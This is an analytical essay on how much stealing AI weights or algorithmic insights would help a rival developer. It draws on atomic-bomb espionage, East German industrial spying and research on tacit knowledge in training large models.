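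Continuing access would also save the rival some research. If the rival had been spending half of its compute on experiments and could move that entire half into training, its C would double, which would be worth another 3 months. This is an upper limit, because the rival would still have to test what it stole and adapt it to its own systems.

### What makes an insight easy to lose and worth having

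Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define an algorithmic insight broadly, as any new technique, method or design know-how, including its practical implementation, that materially improves an AI system. They exclude model weights, raw datasets and knowledge that is already public. An insight can be a prompting trick that takes a few sentences to explain, or a training system that takes tens of thousands of lines of code.

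They describe an insight by six properties. Size is the amount of information in it, and a smaller insight is harder to protect because one person can remember it. Access is the number of people who need it for their work, which may be a few researchers or most of the engineering staff. Medium is where it exists, such as in code, documents, model weights or only someone's head. The same training recipe often exists in several places, so protecting one copy may achieve little. Observability is how much an outsider can infer from the finished product. A subtle training trick may leave no visible trace, but anyone who used a reasoning model could see the basic idea.

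The other two properties affect how much the insight is worth to a thief. Transferability is how well the insight works on other models, hardware and tasks. Shelf life is how long it remains an advantage, which depends on how soon something better replaces it and how soon somebody else finds it.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find no strong correlation between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend. The Transformer's attention mechanism was among the most important ideas in the field, yet someone who understood it could explain it in a conversation. Their evidence comes mainly from a workshop and interviews with 20 experts. They list only one of these as an expert in AI research and most as security specialists, so the evidence is a better guide to how insights are held and lost than to what they are worth. They do not estimate the damage from any particular theft.

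They warn that theft could compress years of AI progress. At the rates they cite, this is true of research time but too strong for the thief's overall lag. Methods improved 9-fold over two years, and a thief who obtained all of that progress would skip two years of research. But compute grew 25-fold over the same two years, and the thief would still need that growth, so the theft would close about 10 months of a 24-month lag.

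### One usable model, or the ability to build later ones

Stolen weights give a thief one model it can use at once, whereas a thief can apply a stolen insight to every model it trains from then on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this reuse a generative advantage, and judge that it makes some insights more strategically valuable than any single model. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it further. A rival that learned the technique before its publication would have gained no model, but could have made every language model it trained much more useful.

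Stealing the weights closes the 30-fold lead on the day of the theft, but the stolen model does not improve, and the rival's own models would have matched it after about 15 months anyway. A rival that steals all the methods instead starts with weaker models but keeps improving them at 15× a year. They pass the model it could have stolen after about 5 months if the lead was mostly methods, or about 10 months if it was mostly compute. The weights are therefore worth more to a rival that wants the capability now, and the methods are worth more to one that can wait and has the means to train.

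Many potential thieves lack those means. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a training recipe is useless to someone without enough compute, data and engineering talent to follow it, unless they can sell it or use it to fill one particular gap. Techniques that improve a finished model, such as further training on a small dataset, need far fewer resources, so a small group could apply them to a model that anyone can download.

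Weights and insights are not entirely separate. A thief can infer some of the methods that produced a model from its weights, and can use the model to generate training data for the next one. If the model can do a large part of AI research itself, the thief can also use it to build later models.

### The value of learning that something works

Sometimes the most useful fact about a rival's method is that it succeeded. Suppose a research programme costs $100 million and would be worth $500 million if it worked, and its potential backers give it a 10% chance. The expected return is $50 million, so they don't fund it. Then they learn that a competitor has made the approach work, and they raise their estimate to 60%. The expected return is now $300 million, so they fund it, even though they have learned nothing about how to do it.

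Knowing which approach worked saves more tests than knowing a few that failed. If one of ten equally promising approaches works and each test costs the same, a laboratory will need 5.5 tests on average to find it. A laboratory that knows only that three of the ten fail will need four on average, and one that knows the answer will need one. When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues classified their experts' remarks, one of their categories was the importance of knowing what does not work.

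Knowing which methods work keeps its value if scale drives progress, and perhaps gains some. Proving that an idea works takes far more compute than inventing it, so a rival who learns that a leader has kept a method in its largest model gets the result of an experiment it could not have run itself. That result fits in a sentence, but the leader may have spent more to get it than to invent the method.

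A company that sells its models can't hide for long that an approach works. In a discussion beneath *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, its author distinguishes secret achievements from secret techniques, and imagines a race in which everyone knows roughly how capable the competing projects are but not how they got there. Commercial AI comes close to this. Before OpenAI released o1, rivals had to guess whether training a model to reason at length was worth a large investment. Once o1 was on sale, they could measure how well the approach worked. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that OpenAI made this innovation first and that others, including Anthropic, had since made it too.

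### How much is there to steal?

People who consider algorithmic secrets decisive point out that the leading companies have stopped publishing. Until a few years ago the main ideas were public, so anyone with enough money could build a fairly good model. Now most advances at the frontier happen inside a few companies, whose methods should increasingly differ from what outsiders know. On this view, the accumulated secrets could eventually be worth as much as having 10 or even 100 times more compute, which is far more than a rival loses through chip restrictions. A government that restricts chips while the methods leak would lose much of the advantage it had gained.

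The larger figures require secrets to last a long time. At 3× a year, a 10-fold advantage in methods takes about two years to accumulate and a 100-fold one takes more than four, and rivals must not find or learn any of it in that time. But the argument doesn't rely only on slow accumulation. The companies may be developing the next paradigm now, and if training on ordinary text stops producing gains, a rival without the new idea could add compute and improve little. Stealing the idea would then save the rival all the time it would have needed to find it independently. E = A × C can't represent this case, because it assumes that enough compute can always make up for a missing method. If Byrnes is right that intelligence has a simple core that one graphics card could train, the thief would need hardly any other resource.

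Buck and Anders, in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, doubt that AI companies have much valuable secret knowledge. Their post, on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates that what an outside researcher would learn by joining a frontier company is about as useful as seeing 2.5 months into the future. Company employees they asked gave a similar median estimate. Buck and Anders think a technical employee learns more than half of what separates an outsider from the chief executive. If the benefit rises in proportion to the knowledge gained, knowing everything the chief executive knows would be worth less than 5 months.

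Buck and Anders's main evidence about methods is that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are not far behind closed ones, despite having less compute and worse data. They also name some secrets that mattered. Anthropic and OpenAI knew the Chinchilla result, on how to balance model size and data, before DeepMind published it. OpenAI worked on reasoning models for at least ten months before it released o1. OpenAI also learned well before outsiders that scaling up reinforcement learning on long, multi-step tasks would not by itself bring massive gains. All of this is now fairly public, and Buck and Anders suspect that the companies hold fewer secrets of this importance today.

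Their figure of 2.5 months, however, concerns what would help someone make AI safer, not what a rival developer would gain. For safety work, the details of a network's design matter little. A competitor might care most about the details they set aside, such as the mix of training data, which even open-weight developers often keep secret. They also acknowledge that many open-weight models were probably trained on the outputs of closed ones, so the small gap in performance understates how far behind the open-weight developers' methods are.

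The outsider they have in mind is also unusually well informed, since he talks to company researchers all the time and sometimes hears what sound like leaks of important secrets. He has little left to learn, perhaps partly because the ideas have already spread. This would fit a field in which insights matter a great deal to progress but do not stay with one company long enough to give it a lead.

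Direct measurements of the companies' advantage do not settle the dispute. Mertens and colleagues estimated that OpenAI was between 1.4 and 80 times as efficient as a small developer. In the model above, stealing that entire advantage would save the small developer between 6 weeks and 19 months. The estimate also includes OpenAI's gains from better data, which stealing an idea may not transfer. A large foreign competitor presumably starts with better methods than a small developer, so it would gain less.

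The two sides disagree less about the future. Buck and Anders think competition currently pushes companies to release models soon after training them, which gives outsiders regular evidence of what works. If a company's AI systems had sped up its research and it felt safely ahead, it could delay its releases. Outsiders would then see less, and each month of delay would cover more progress. If AI systems made methods improve 10× a year instead of 3×, a rival five months behind would trail by a factor of 2.6 instead of 1.6.

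## What did atomic espionage transfer, and what did it not?

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, about four years after the first American test. The bomb was a copy of an American design that Soviet spies had obtained from the Manhattan Project. Historians have studied decrypted Soviet cables and notes from the KGB's archives, so they know far more about these thefts than outsiders know about thefts from AI developers. They can compare what the spies sent with what Soviet scientists still had to do, and estimate how much time the spying saved.

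### An idea, 10,000 pages and a few samples

The Manhattan Project built two kinds of bomb. The simpler kind used enriched uranium, which is slow and expensive to produce because a plant has to separate a rare form of the metal from the common one. The other kind used plutonium, which reactors make from uranium. This bomb depended on implosion, which means compressing the plutonium with explosives. Implosion was very hard to make work, but the idea can be stated in one sentence.

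Moscow received the implosion design from two spies, the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall. The second report was valuable even where it repeated the first, because the FBI might have planted a false design, and the leaders of the Soviet project had reason to fear execution if their first test failed. If they saw a one in five chance that the FBI controlled any given source, and the sources were independent, the chance that it controlled both was one in 25.

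Most of the Manhattan Project's effort went into producing uranium and plutonium, and the spies reported on that work too. Hall and Fuchs described methods of separating uranium, Russell McNutt supplied plans of the plant at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and Alan Nunn May passed on data about a Canadian reactor. In *Spies* (2009), John Earl Haynes, Harvey Klehr and Alexander Vassiliev put the total at about 10,000 pages of technical material. Moscow also received a few samples, including 162 micrograms of enriched uranium from Nunn May.

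The list of known spies may still be incomplete. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) reports that Klehr and Haynes identified another, Oscar Seborer, some 70 years later. An associate claimed that Seborer had handed over "the formula" for the bomb, but it is unclear what he passed on.

### Groves and the Smyth Report

In August 1945, days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the American government published an official account of the atomic bomb project, known as the Smyth Report. Alex Wellerstein's *Restricted Data* (2021), a history of nuclear secrecy, gives several reasons for publishing it. Some officials felt that citizens of a democracy ought to know about something so important, and some expected the Soviet Union to learn most of the contents anyway. An official account would also show tens of thousands of former employees what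 they could discuss. General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, worried that uncontrolled leaks would start a dispute that reached Congress.

Groves thought the most advanced technical details were the secrets worth guarding, and the Smyth Report left them out. His critics in the federal government replied that the outline itself would save a rival the most time. In *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), the historian Michael Gordin judges that the critics were "more right than wrong" in the conditions of the late 1940s. The report revealed how large the effort had been and which approaches might work, and its omissions hinted at some approaches that probably wouldn't work. Soviet managers used it as a guide to separating uranium, a checklist of problems to solve, and a textbook for the many thousands of engineers and workers they drafted into the project.

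The spies' material, unlike a published report, could not reach all those people. According to Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, was not allowed to tell his colleagues about the espionage. Instead, he proposed promising lines of research and raised ideas in meetings and seminars, and the physicists then investigated them independently.

Even if Gordin is right, the details had some value. Spies filled some of the gaps that Groves had left in the report, though neither Groves nor his critics knew this when they argued. A country without spies would have learned less from the report. AI companies now make a similar choice to Groves's when they announce a new kind of model and explain roughly how it works, but keep the training recipe secret.

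### How much time did the spies save?

The best-known estimate comes from David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), which concludes that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence about the American one. By that estimate, espionage saved two to three years. It cut the Soviet lag behind the first American test from six or seven years to about four, a reduction of between a third and a little under half.

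Holloway bases this on what the Soviet Union already had: strong schools of physics and radiochemistry, competent engineers, and scientists who, between 1939 and 1941, had gone a long way towards working out the conditions for an explosive chain reaction. These strengths also allowed the Soviets to use the stolen information well. He also thinks espionage would have saved more time if the leadership had taken it seriously during the war. Stalin and his ministers knew a good deal about the Manhattan Project but felt no urgency. A KGB officer blamed this on the doubts of Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police.

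Gordin questions whether spying saved any time. Soviet scientists put so much work into checking, rechecking and adapting the stolen data that they might have done about as well without it. He accepts that they "surely saved much uncertainty".

Checking a design is usually easier than inventing one, so espionage probably saved some time. Holloway's estimate of two to three years is plausible, although it appears to be an informed judgement rather than a calculation. But Gordin's point about uncertainty matters even if espionage saved no time on average. A project certain to take four years is no faster on average than one with equal chances of taking two years or six, but the leaders of the first project can plan around the date and don't risk waiting six years.

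Haynes, Klehr and Vassiliev show why saving even a little time could matter. Before the Soviet Union had the bomb, Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South because he feared the United States would intervene. In 1950 he agreed, partly because he thought Soviet nuclear weapons would deter the Americans. If the Soviet Union had not had the bomb until 1952, the Korean War might have started later or not at all.

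### What the Soviet Union had to supply itself

The spies could send reports and drawings, but the Soviet Union still had to find uranium ore, build the reactors and staff them with trained workers. It also needed its own scientists who could tell whether the stolen data was right.

Spies who moved to the Soviet Union did not solve the problem of transferring expertise. George Koval and Seborer went there after working on the American project, but the Soviet authorities did not trust them enough to make full use of what they knew.

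The United States and its allies had tried to prevent other countries from building a bomb by buying up the world's high-quality uranium ore. Soviet ore was poor, and enriching enough uranium from it for the simpler type of bomb would have been slow and expensive. The ore was adequate for making plutonium, but a plutonium bomb needed implosion, and the spies had supplied a design for that. The stolen design therefore weakened the control on materials, because it showed Soviet scientists how to build a bomb with the ore they could get.

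A government that restricts exports of AI chips faces a similar risk. A stolen method that gets good results from fewer or older chips would undermine the restriction, even if the method were worth less to the company that invented it.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In the early 1960s, American officials worried about how many more countries could build nuclear weapons. Livermore Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory in California, ran an experiment to find out how far a few physicists could get without secret information. The National Security Archive (2025) has published the surviving records, though the government still withholds most of the technical content.

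The Nth Country Experiment began in the spring of 1964 with two physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished their doctorates. A third, Robert Selden, joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could use only open publications, along with unclassified computing and technical support from the laboratory. They had to communicate with the supervising committee in writing, because they might have inferred the right approach from an expert's facial expression.

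By the end of 1966, after about three person-years of work, they had completed a design for a plutonium implosion bomb. Nobody built it, but James Frank, a veteran weapons designer at Livermore, told them after their final briefing that its yield would have been of the same order of magnitude as that of the Hiroshima bomb. Implosion was the most valuable single idea that Fuchs and Hall had passed to Moscow, and twenty years later three newcomers with a good library could design a bomb that used it.

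The three said they had an advantage over the Manhattan Project's scientists because they knew that a bomb could be built and could read two decades of published research on explosives, nuclear physics and reactors. When officials asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, because these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

The experiment tested only design. By its estimates, producing the plutonium would also have required a reactor and processing plants costing about $60 million, running costs of about $10 million a year, and a staff of several hundred. Frank also doubted the popular belief that a few sheets of paper could carry the secret of the bomb to another country. He thought blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that understanding was much harder to transfer, partly because weapons work relies on tacit knowledge.

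How long a secret stays useful therefore depends on what else is public. Stealing the implosion design helped in 1945, when nothing comparable was in print. By the mid-1960s, stealing it would have saved a few person-years of design work, and the plutonium would have been as hard to make as before.

### Twenty years of East German industrial espionage

The atomic race happened only once, so we can't observe how it would have gone without the spies. East Germany provides many more observations. Its security ministry, the Stasi, kept a database of the scientific and technical information its informants in the West supplied, and the database survived the fall of the Berlin Wall. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2017) used it to measure espionage's effect on the East German economy between 1970 and 1989.

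The database records 189,725 items, each with a date, a source and keywords. The two economists used the keywords to link 151,627 of the items to 16 sectors of industry, such as chemicals and electronics. They compared these flows with total factor productivity, which is output after accounting for the labour and capital that went into it. For each sector they defined

gap = ln(West German productivity / East German productivity)

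and estimated

change in gap over the next three years = β × (items received in the past three years / sector output) + other factors

The other factors were the difference in patent applications, the initial gap, and fixed effects for each sector and year. A negative β means sectors that received more stolen information caught up faster. The estimate was −0.049 (standard error 0.013). Increasing the flow of information by one standard deviation narrowed the gap by about 0.07, or roughly 7%.

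The Stasi chose where to spy, so this result could reflect its choices rather than the effects of the information. If it concentrated on sectors that were about to catch up anyway, for example, espionage would look more useful than it was. Glitz and Meyersson tried to address this in two ways. They first used only the flow expected from informants already in place in 1970, whom the Stasi could not have recruited with later needs in mind. They then looked at what happened after productive informants stopped reporting, perhaps because they had retired or lost their jobs. Both approaches gave larger effects than the main estimate, although the differences could be due to chance. Glitz and Meyersson also tested whether the same flows predicted changes in productivity, relative to West Germany's, in 18 other developed countries with which East Germany did not share its information. They found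 no significant effect overall.

The published version, Glitz and Meyersson (2020), concludes that without espionage the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. The comparable figure in the 2017 version was about 6%, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) estimates the return at roughly 10 billion euros a year. In either version of the paper, espionage left most of the productivity gap in place. By the 2017 figures, West German industry was still 2.9 times as productive as East German industry in 1989.

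A small part of the material seems to have accounted for most of the effect. Stasi evaluators gave the top mark, "very valuable", to only 2.8% of the items they graded, and the estimated effect of one of these items was many times the average. Items with middling grades, which made up the bulk, had no detectable effect. Low-graded items also appeared to help, which suggests that the evaluators sometimes misjudged what they had. Still, the overall pattern fits the atomic case, in which one design mattered more than thousands of other pages.

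Espionage also helped most where East Germany was already close behind. In the quarter of cases with the smallest productivity gap, the estimated effect was 0.388. It fell to 0.128 and 0.065 in the next two quarters, and to 0.032, which is indistinguishable from zero, in the quarter with the largest gap. This is probably because engineers must already know a good deal to use stolen information, as Holloway found with Soviet physicists.

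### What happened to research at home

Sectors that received more information applied for fewer patents afterwards. East German firms seem to have done less research of their own when the Stasi could supply the results. The 2017 study simulated the economy without espionage. By the end, the productivity gap would have been about 0.083 wider if patenting had stayed at its actual level, and 0.061 wider if patenting had risen to compensate. By this estimate, the lost research cancelled roughly a quarter of the productivity gain that espionage would otherwise have produced.

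Electronics shows the limits of the strategy. It was the Stasi's main target by far, with about 100,000 items. Early on, East German engineers copied the IBM 360, a leading mainframe computer of the 1960s. In 1986 the head of the optics firm Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for documents and samples of the one-megabit memory chip, and informants delivered relevant material in 1988. But West German electronics was 376% more productive than East German electronics in 1972, and 416% more productive in 1989. In the simulation, the 1989 gap would have been 562% without espionage. Even this may overstate the benefit of espionage, because the simulation applies the same average effect to every sector, and electronics was further behind than most.

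The historian Kristie Macrakis considers the Stasi's technical espionage ultimately a failure, because the secrecy it required clashed with the openness that research needs. In an article excerpted by OODA Loop, she argues that it stalled when East Germany turned to advanced computing. Meyersson agrees in part, calling espionage "a way to keep up" but not to lead. In *Out of Sight*, Zatlin questions whether the Stasi's spying mattered much to the economy at all, but his argument rests on one agent's career. The statistical study covers the whole flow of information, so it is better evidence on the average effect. Macrakis's account helps explain why the average effect was no higher in the sector the Stasi cared about most.

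East German espionage had no measurable effect on West German productivity, probably because firms in the two countries rarely competed in the same markets. Companies that do compete with the thief may suffer more. Kao and Tadepalli (2026), in *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, studied 164 publicly known incidents involving American firms, most of which benefited China. Revenue and research spending at the targeted firms fell by about 40% within five years. Firms that spies had targeted unsuccessfully had no such decline, which suggests that the thefts caused it. American exports in the affected sectors also fell, but Kao and Tadepalli found no evidence that China gained a larger share of the world market, so a victim's losses are a poor guide to how much the thief gained.

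The losses were concentrated in industries that spend relatively little on research, where a stolen technology stays valuable for longer. That suggests each theft would do less damage in AI, where methods change quickly. However, firms and prosecutors don't disclose every theft, and the known cases may be the more serious ones.

### Where the comparison with AI holds

Like the Manhattan Project, AI developers hold both ideas that can be stated briefly and a large amount of engineering detail, and they depend on physical inputs that governments can restrict. As with the bomb, theft should help capable rivals most, because a foreign company that already trains large models can test a stolen method and fit it into its own system.

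But a stolen AI model would become outdated faster than a stolen bomb design. The Soviet bomb of 1949 copied a four-year-old design and was still powerful enough to change Stalin's calculations about Korea. If effective compute at the frontier grows 15-fold a year, the rate used earlier to convert a lead into months, a four-year-old frontier model would have about one fifty-thousandth as much as a current one. A single theft would therefore not keep an AI developer at the frontier for long, though it could make the Soviet Union a nuclear power. In this respect, AI is closer to East German electronics, where the technology being copied kept advancing.

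AI engineering details are also easier to use in some ways. Soviet workers had to build a plant from drawings, whereas someone who steals training code can copy it immediately and run it on suitable hardware. Stolen methods can also take fewer resources to check, because a small training run is enough to test many of them, though not those whose effects depend on scale.

AI has no obvious equivalent of the industrial effort needed to enrich uranium and make plutonium. A developer can buy chips from companies that already make them, unless governments block the sales. The physical barrier is therefore lower than the one the Soviet Union faced, and more of a leader's advantage lies in things that spies can steal.

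Unlike nuclear weapons work, most leading AI work takes place in private companies that sell their products, and commercial technology tends to be less well protected than weapons programmes. A. Q. Khan, a central figure in Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme, acquired crucial knowledge while working in the Dutch civilian nuclear industry, where security was lax because the Netherlands had no nuclear weapons to protect.

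AI spies would probably have different motives too. The Manhattan Project spies acted mainly out of communist conviction, since few people would risk execution or decades in prison for money. An AI employee might act out of nationalism or a belief that software should be open. But money is likely to matter more than it did in 1945, because someone who takes secrets from a company often risks only dismissal or a lawsuit. If the theft benefits a foreign government, however, an individual can face up to 15 years in prison and a fine of up to $5 million under the American Economic Espionage Act of 1996.

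## How much of the know-how cannot be written down?

A thief with stolen training code can run it immediately on suitable hardware. But when a run fails, or the thief wants a different model, someone has to decide what to change, and the skill to decide well may not be in the files. The value of a theft therefore depends partly on how much of that skill people can write down.

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, thought that much skill is hard to put into words. In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), he gave the example of riding a bicycle: he could ride one but couldn't explain how he kept his balance. His 1966 book *The Tacit Dimension* starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can pick out a familiar face among a million, but they can't say how.

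### Copying a laser from the literature

In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure, and physicists elsewhere set out to build their own. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced how seven British laboratories tried to build one. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version once could build another in a few days. The literature was also large, with about 13 papers a quarter citing the original article.

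Yet nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned another that had a working laser, or had sent someone to work there.

Secrecy was part of the problem. Competing laboratories would answer a visitor's questions but volunteer nothing, so visitors who didn't know what to ask left without the information they needed. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always contains enough to show that its authors did the work, but never enough for anyone else to repeat it.

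Often, though, the source laboratory did not know which details mattered. Physics Today's *Q&A* with Collins gives an example. A physicist who had seen a working laser would build a metal frame to hold a large, heavy capacitor close to the top electrode, while one with only the circuit diagram would naturally put the capacitor on the bench. The connecting lead was then so long that its inductance (its opposition to sudden changes in current) kept the laser from working.

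Written information could also mislead. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes needed very accurate machining. A laboratory that tried to follow the equations could not overcome the difficulties. Another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates that cooperation here would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

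His finding about go-betweens is the most relevant to espionage. He heard of two attempts to learn to build the laser from someone who had all the details but had never built one, and both failed. An informant who copies documents without doing the work is in the same position. Fuchs and Hall were better placed to pass on know-how because they worked on the atomic bomb as physicists.

### Skills that lapse

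MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that weapons design also depends on tacit knowledge, so if the designers stopped work and trained no successors, anyone who later wanted the bomb would have to partly reinvent it. In their newspaper summary, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they note that the Soviet Union took four years to copy the American plutonium bomb, slightly longer than the Americans took to make the original, even though the Soviets had Fuchs's detailed description. Britain also took longer than the Manhattan Project, although several British scientists had worked on the American bomb.

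These delays are weaker evidence than they look. The four years include the time Soviet engineers needed to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war, as well as any time lost through missing skills. The Nth Country Experiment also suggests that newcomers can work out a basic design without learning from experienced designers in person. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that people willing to take shortcuts could build a crude device fairly quickly.

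Their interviews are better evidence about advanced weapons. American designers were emphatic that their simulation programs, some with up to a million lines of code, did not remove the need for human judgement. Only a few dozen people in the country had full experience. (Experts do have an interest in thinking themselves hard to replace.)

### Tacit, or only unwritten?

Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that nobody has formulated explicitly and that perhaps nobody can. These two conditions are very different, because a patient spy or a new employee can write down what others merely haven't.

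Economists have made this objection most forcefully. Cowan, David and Foray (2000) argue in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* that knowledge often stays unwritten because writing it down isn't worth the expense to the people who have it. A group may also know its own manual so well that nobody opens it, and an outsider who never sees the manual then concludes that the skill cannot be written down.

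Much of the laser story fits their view. Once somebody knows that the capacitor's lead must be short, they can write that down in one sentence. Collins later moved some way towards this position. Western laboratories had failed for about 20 years to repeat Russian measurements of how long a sapphire crystal goes on vibrating, partly because the Russians had subtle ways of hanging the crystal from a greased silk thread. A Glasgow team succeeded after exchanging visits with the Moscow group. Even so, Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, suggested that a small addition to written reports would help others repeat such experiments.

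One could distinguish unwritten knowledge from tacit knowledge by giving competent newcomers the fullest possible written account, with no access to its authors, and seeing whether they succeed. If they fail, the authors add whatever was missing and another group tries. The failures should stop after a few rounds if the knowledge was only unwritten, but if it was tacit, newcomers will still need long practice however detailed the account becomes. Collins reports the start of one such trial, in which physicists at an American university set out to build a TEA laser from an unusually complete article with scale drawings, photographs and part numbers. They began by telephoning the authors to check the tolerances, and then decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium.

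The laser also shows that a skilled team can succeed without knowing why. No spy could have copied the rule about the lead from the first laboratory's papers, because the people there did not yet know they were following it.

### What it takes to train a model

A large training run calls on many skills, and most of them are closer to the unwritten kind.

Setting the learning rate used to depend heavily on experience, but developers can now estimate it with a formula fitted to small models, as Patel and Han did. This know-how can therefore mostly be written down. A stolen settings file gives the right value for only one model, but a thief who has the formula can also estimate it for the next.

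Choosing and mixing data is harder to classify. A finished mix can be written down as a list of sources and their proportions, but finding a good one takes long and often dull work. Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)* describes Tülu 3, an openly documented 2024 project at the research institute Ai2 to turn pretrained models into useful assistants. Its author, who worked on the project, guesses that curating data took most of the hours, and names people willing to persist with data experiments as the second bottleneck after compute. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* suggests that knowing which data to select may be partly tacit. Some of it probably is, but developers have been turning that judgement into software, such as the classifier that chose the text for UltraFineWeb. Someone who steals the classifier gets a usable part of the judgement.

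The best-known public record of what goes wrong during training is the logbook for OPT-175B, a language model about the size of GPT-3 that Meta released in 2022. Meta trained it for about two months on 992 A100 chips in 124 machines. Hardware faults led to at least 35 manual restarts, and the engineers swapped out more than 100 machines. At times the loss shot upwards instead of falling, and the engineers lowered the learning rate and restarted from an earlier saved copy of the model.

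The engineers still had to choose which saved copy of the model to restart from. They noticed that the loss tended to rise sharply when two other numbers became abnormal: the size of the signals in the network's last layer, and a multiplier that kept small values from vanishing in 16-bit arithmetic. They began restarting from copies saved before those numbers became abnormal, and they published the rule. So an unwritten skill became a written rule within a single project. Part of it later became obsolete because many developers adopted a number format that doesn't need the multiplier.

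*The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) is a similar record from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and describes how it trained a small model called SmolLM3. About 1 trillion tokens into a run of 11 trillion, the engineers saw that the model was scoring worse than a smaller predecessor had at the same stage. They had split each layer across several chips and mistakenly started every chip's share from the same random seed. They fixed the bug and restarted training from the beginning. The fix takes about one line of code, but it took more skill to notice that the scores were too low and trace the fault to how the chips shared the work. Part of that skill can be written down, because the team had the earlier model's scores to compare with, and any developer can copy that check.

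The skill of judging which small experiments will hold at scale is more often tacit. When developers can test a method at a series of increasing sizes, the procedure is explicit and they mainly need compute. About 80% of Tülu 3's experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters and finished within a day, about 19% used one with 70 billion, and only a handful used the full 405 billion. Interconnects reports that post-training results usually carry over well to larger models. Pretraining allows fewer attempts. A leader sometimes has to commit to a large run with changes that nobody has tested together, which developers call a "yolo run", and managing these well is "a coveted skill". No one has published a rule for it. It is also hard to tell who has the skill, because each person makes few such decisions and some will succeed by luck.

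Some of the know-how lies in how the team is organised. Interconnects advises keeping the core group small and in one room if possible, expecting failed runs, and never forcing somebody's contribution into the final model to keep them happy. A rival could easily copy this advice but would find it harder to follow. According to the post, Meta had still not found the right culture at the time, despite its talent and resources. Taber (2013), reviewing a later book by Collins, explains that Collins had come to see some tacit knowledge as belonging to a group instead of to any one member, such as the craft knowledge that moves between laboratories only through exchanges of staff. If this is true of training teams, a single recruit or defector takes away only part of what the team knows how to do. The 41-fold spread in efficiency among models from the same developer suggests that a team cannot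 always repeat its own success either, though distillation and errors in the compute estimates account for some of the spread.

Tülu 3 gives a rough idea of how much a good written account helps. More than 20 authors worked on it for four to five months. According to Interconnects, two to four focused engineers could now apply the same approach, and pushing the frontier takes about ten times the resources of repeating well-documented work. These estimates are one participant's judgement, and they concern people who already know the field. But if they are even roughly right, most of what the team learned could be written down.

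### Research taste

Knowing how to choose what to work on is the strongest candidate for knowledge that nobody can write down. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, Polanyi (1966) argued that no rules explain how a scientist finds a good idea for starting an inquiry. The adviser Karpathy describes can judge a student's proposal in a split second, a skill learned from years of seeing projects succeed and fail. In Karpathy's terms, the adviser has mastered the "outer loop" of research, which a doctoral student gradually learns by working alongside such a person.

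Taste seems to improve with training. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah reports that advanced doctoral students at Berkeley have much better taste than beginners, and professors have better taste still. This doesn't show that a leading company has better taste than its nearest rival, which also employs experienced people. The paper leaves that question open, but the answer matters a great deal because taste gives a company no lead if its rival's taste is just as good.

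A spy can pass on the results of good taste, such as a list of the projects a company has expanded or dropped. The list could save a rival many failed experiments, but it won't help with ideas that come up later. To transfer the ability itself, an intelligence service would have to move the researcher. That can go wrong, as it did when the Soviet Union distrusted Koval and Seborer after they moved there. A researcher who takes a job with a competitor can look at new results every day, question a bad plan and train younger colleagues. Companies can hire such people openly, and usually legally, even where taking documents would be illegal.

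The study mentions another route, which is to make some of the taste explicit. A company's internal messages and experiment records presumably contain thousands of cases in which senior researchers judged a proposal, along with what happened when somebody tried it. A rival could use these records to train its own staff, or perhaps a model. This might reproduce part of the experience of working under those researchers, though nobody knows how much, and that would make routine internal records more worth stealing than they look.

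### Do AI systems lower the barrier?

The laser builders could not build a working device from an incomplete description without visits and telephone calls. AI agents, which are models that can run programs and act on the results, could work out the missing details by trying thousands of small corrections. If they can, a leader's unwritten engineering know-how protects it less.

Kirgis and colleagues took two research questions from submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and credits for renting chips. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The agents did all the engineering but failed to satisfy the original authors.

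The engineering went better than expected. Before the runs, 9 of 11 collaborators predicted that an agent would get stuck in errors it could not fix, but the agents repaired most of what broke, including rented machines that kept crashing because a system directory was missing. A person had to fix only one technical fault, in the software that connected the model to its tools. The agents also surveyed the literature and ran hundreds of experiments.

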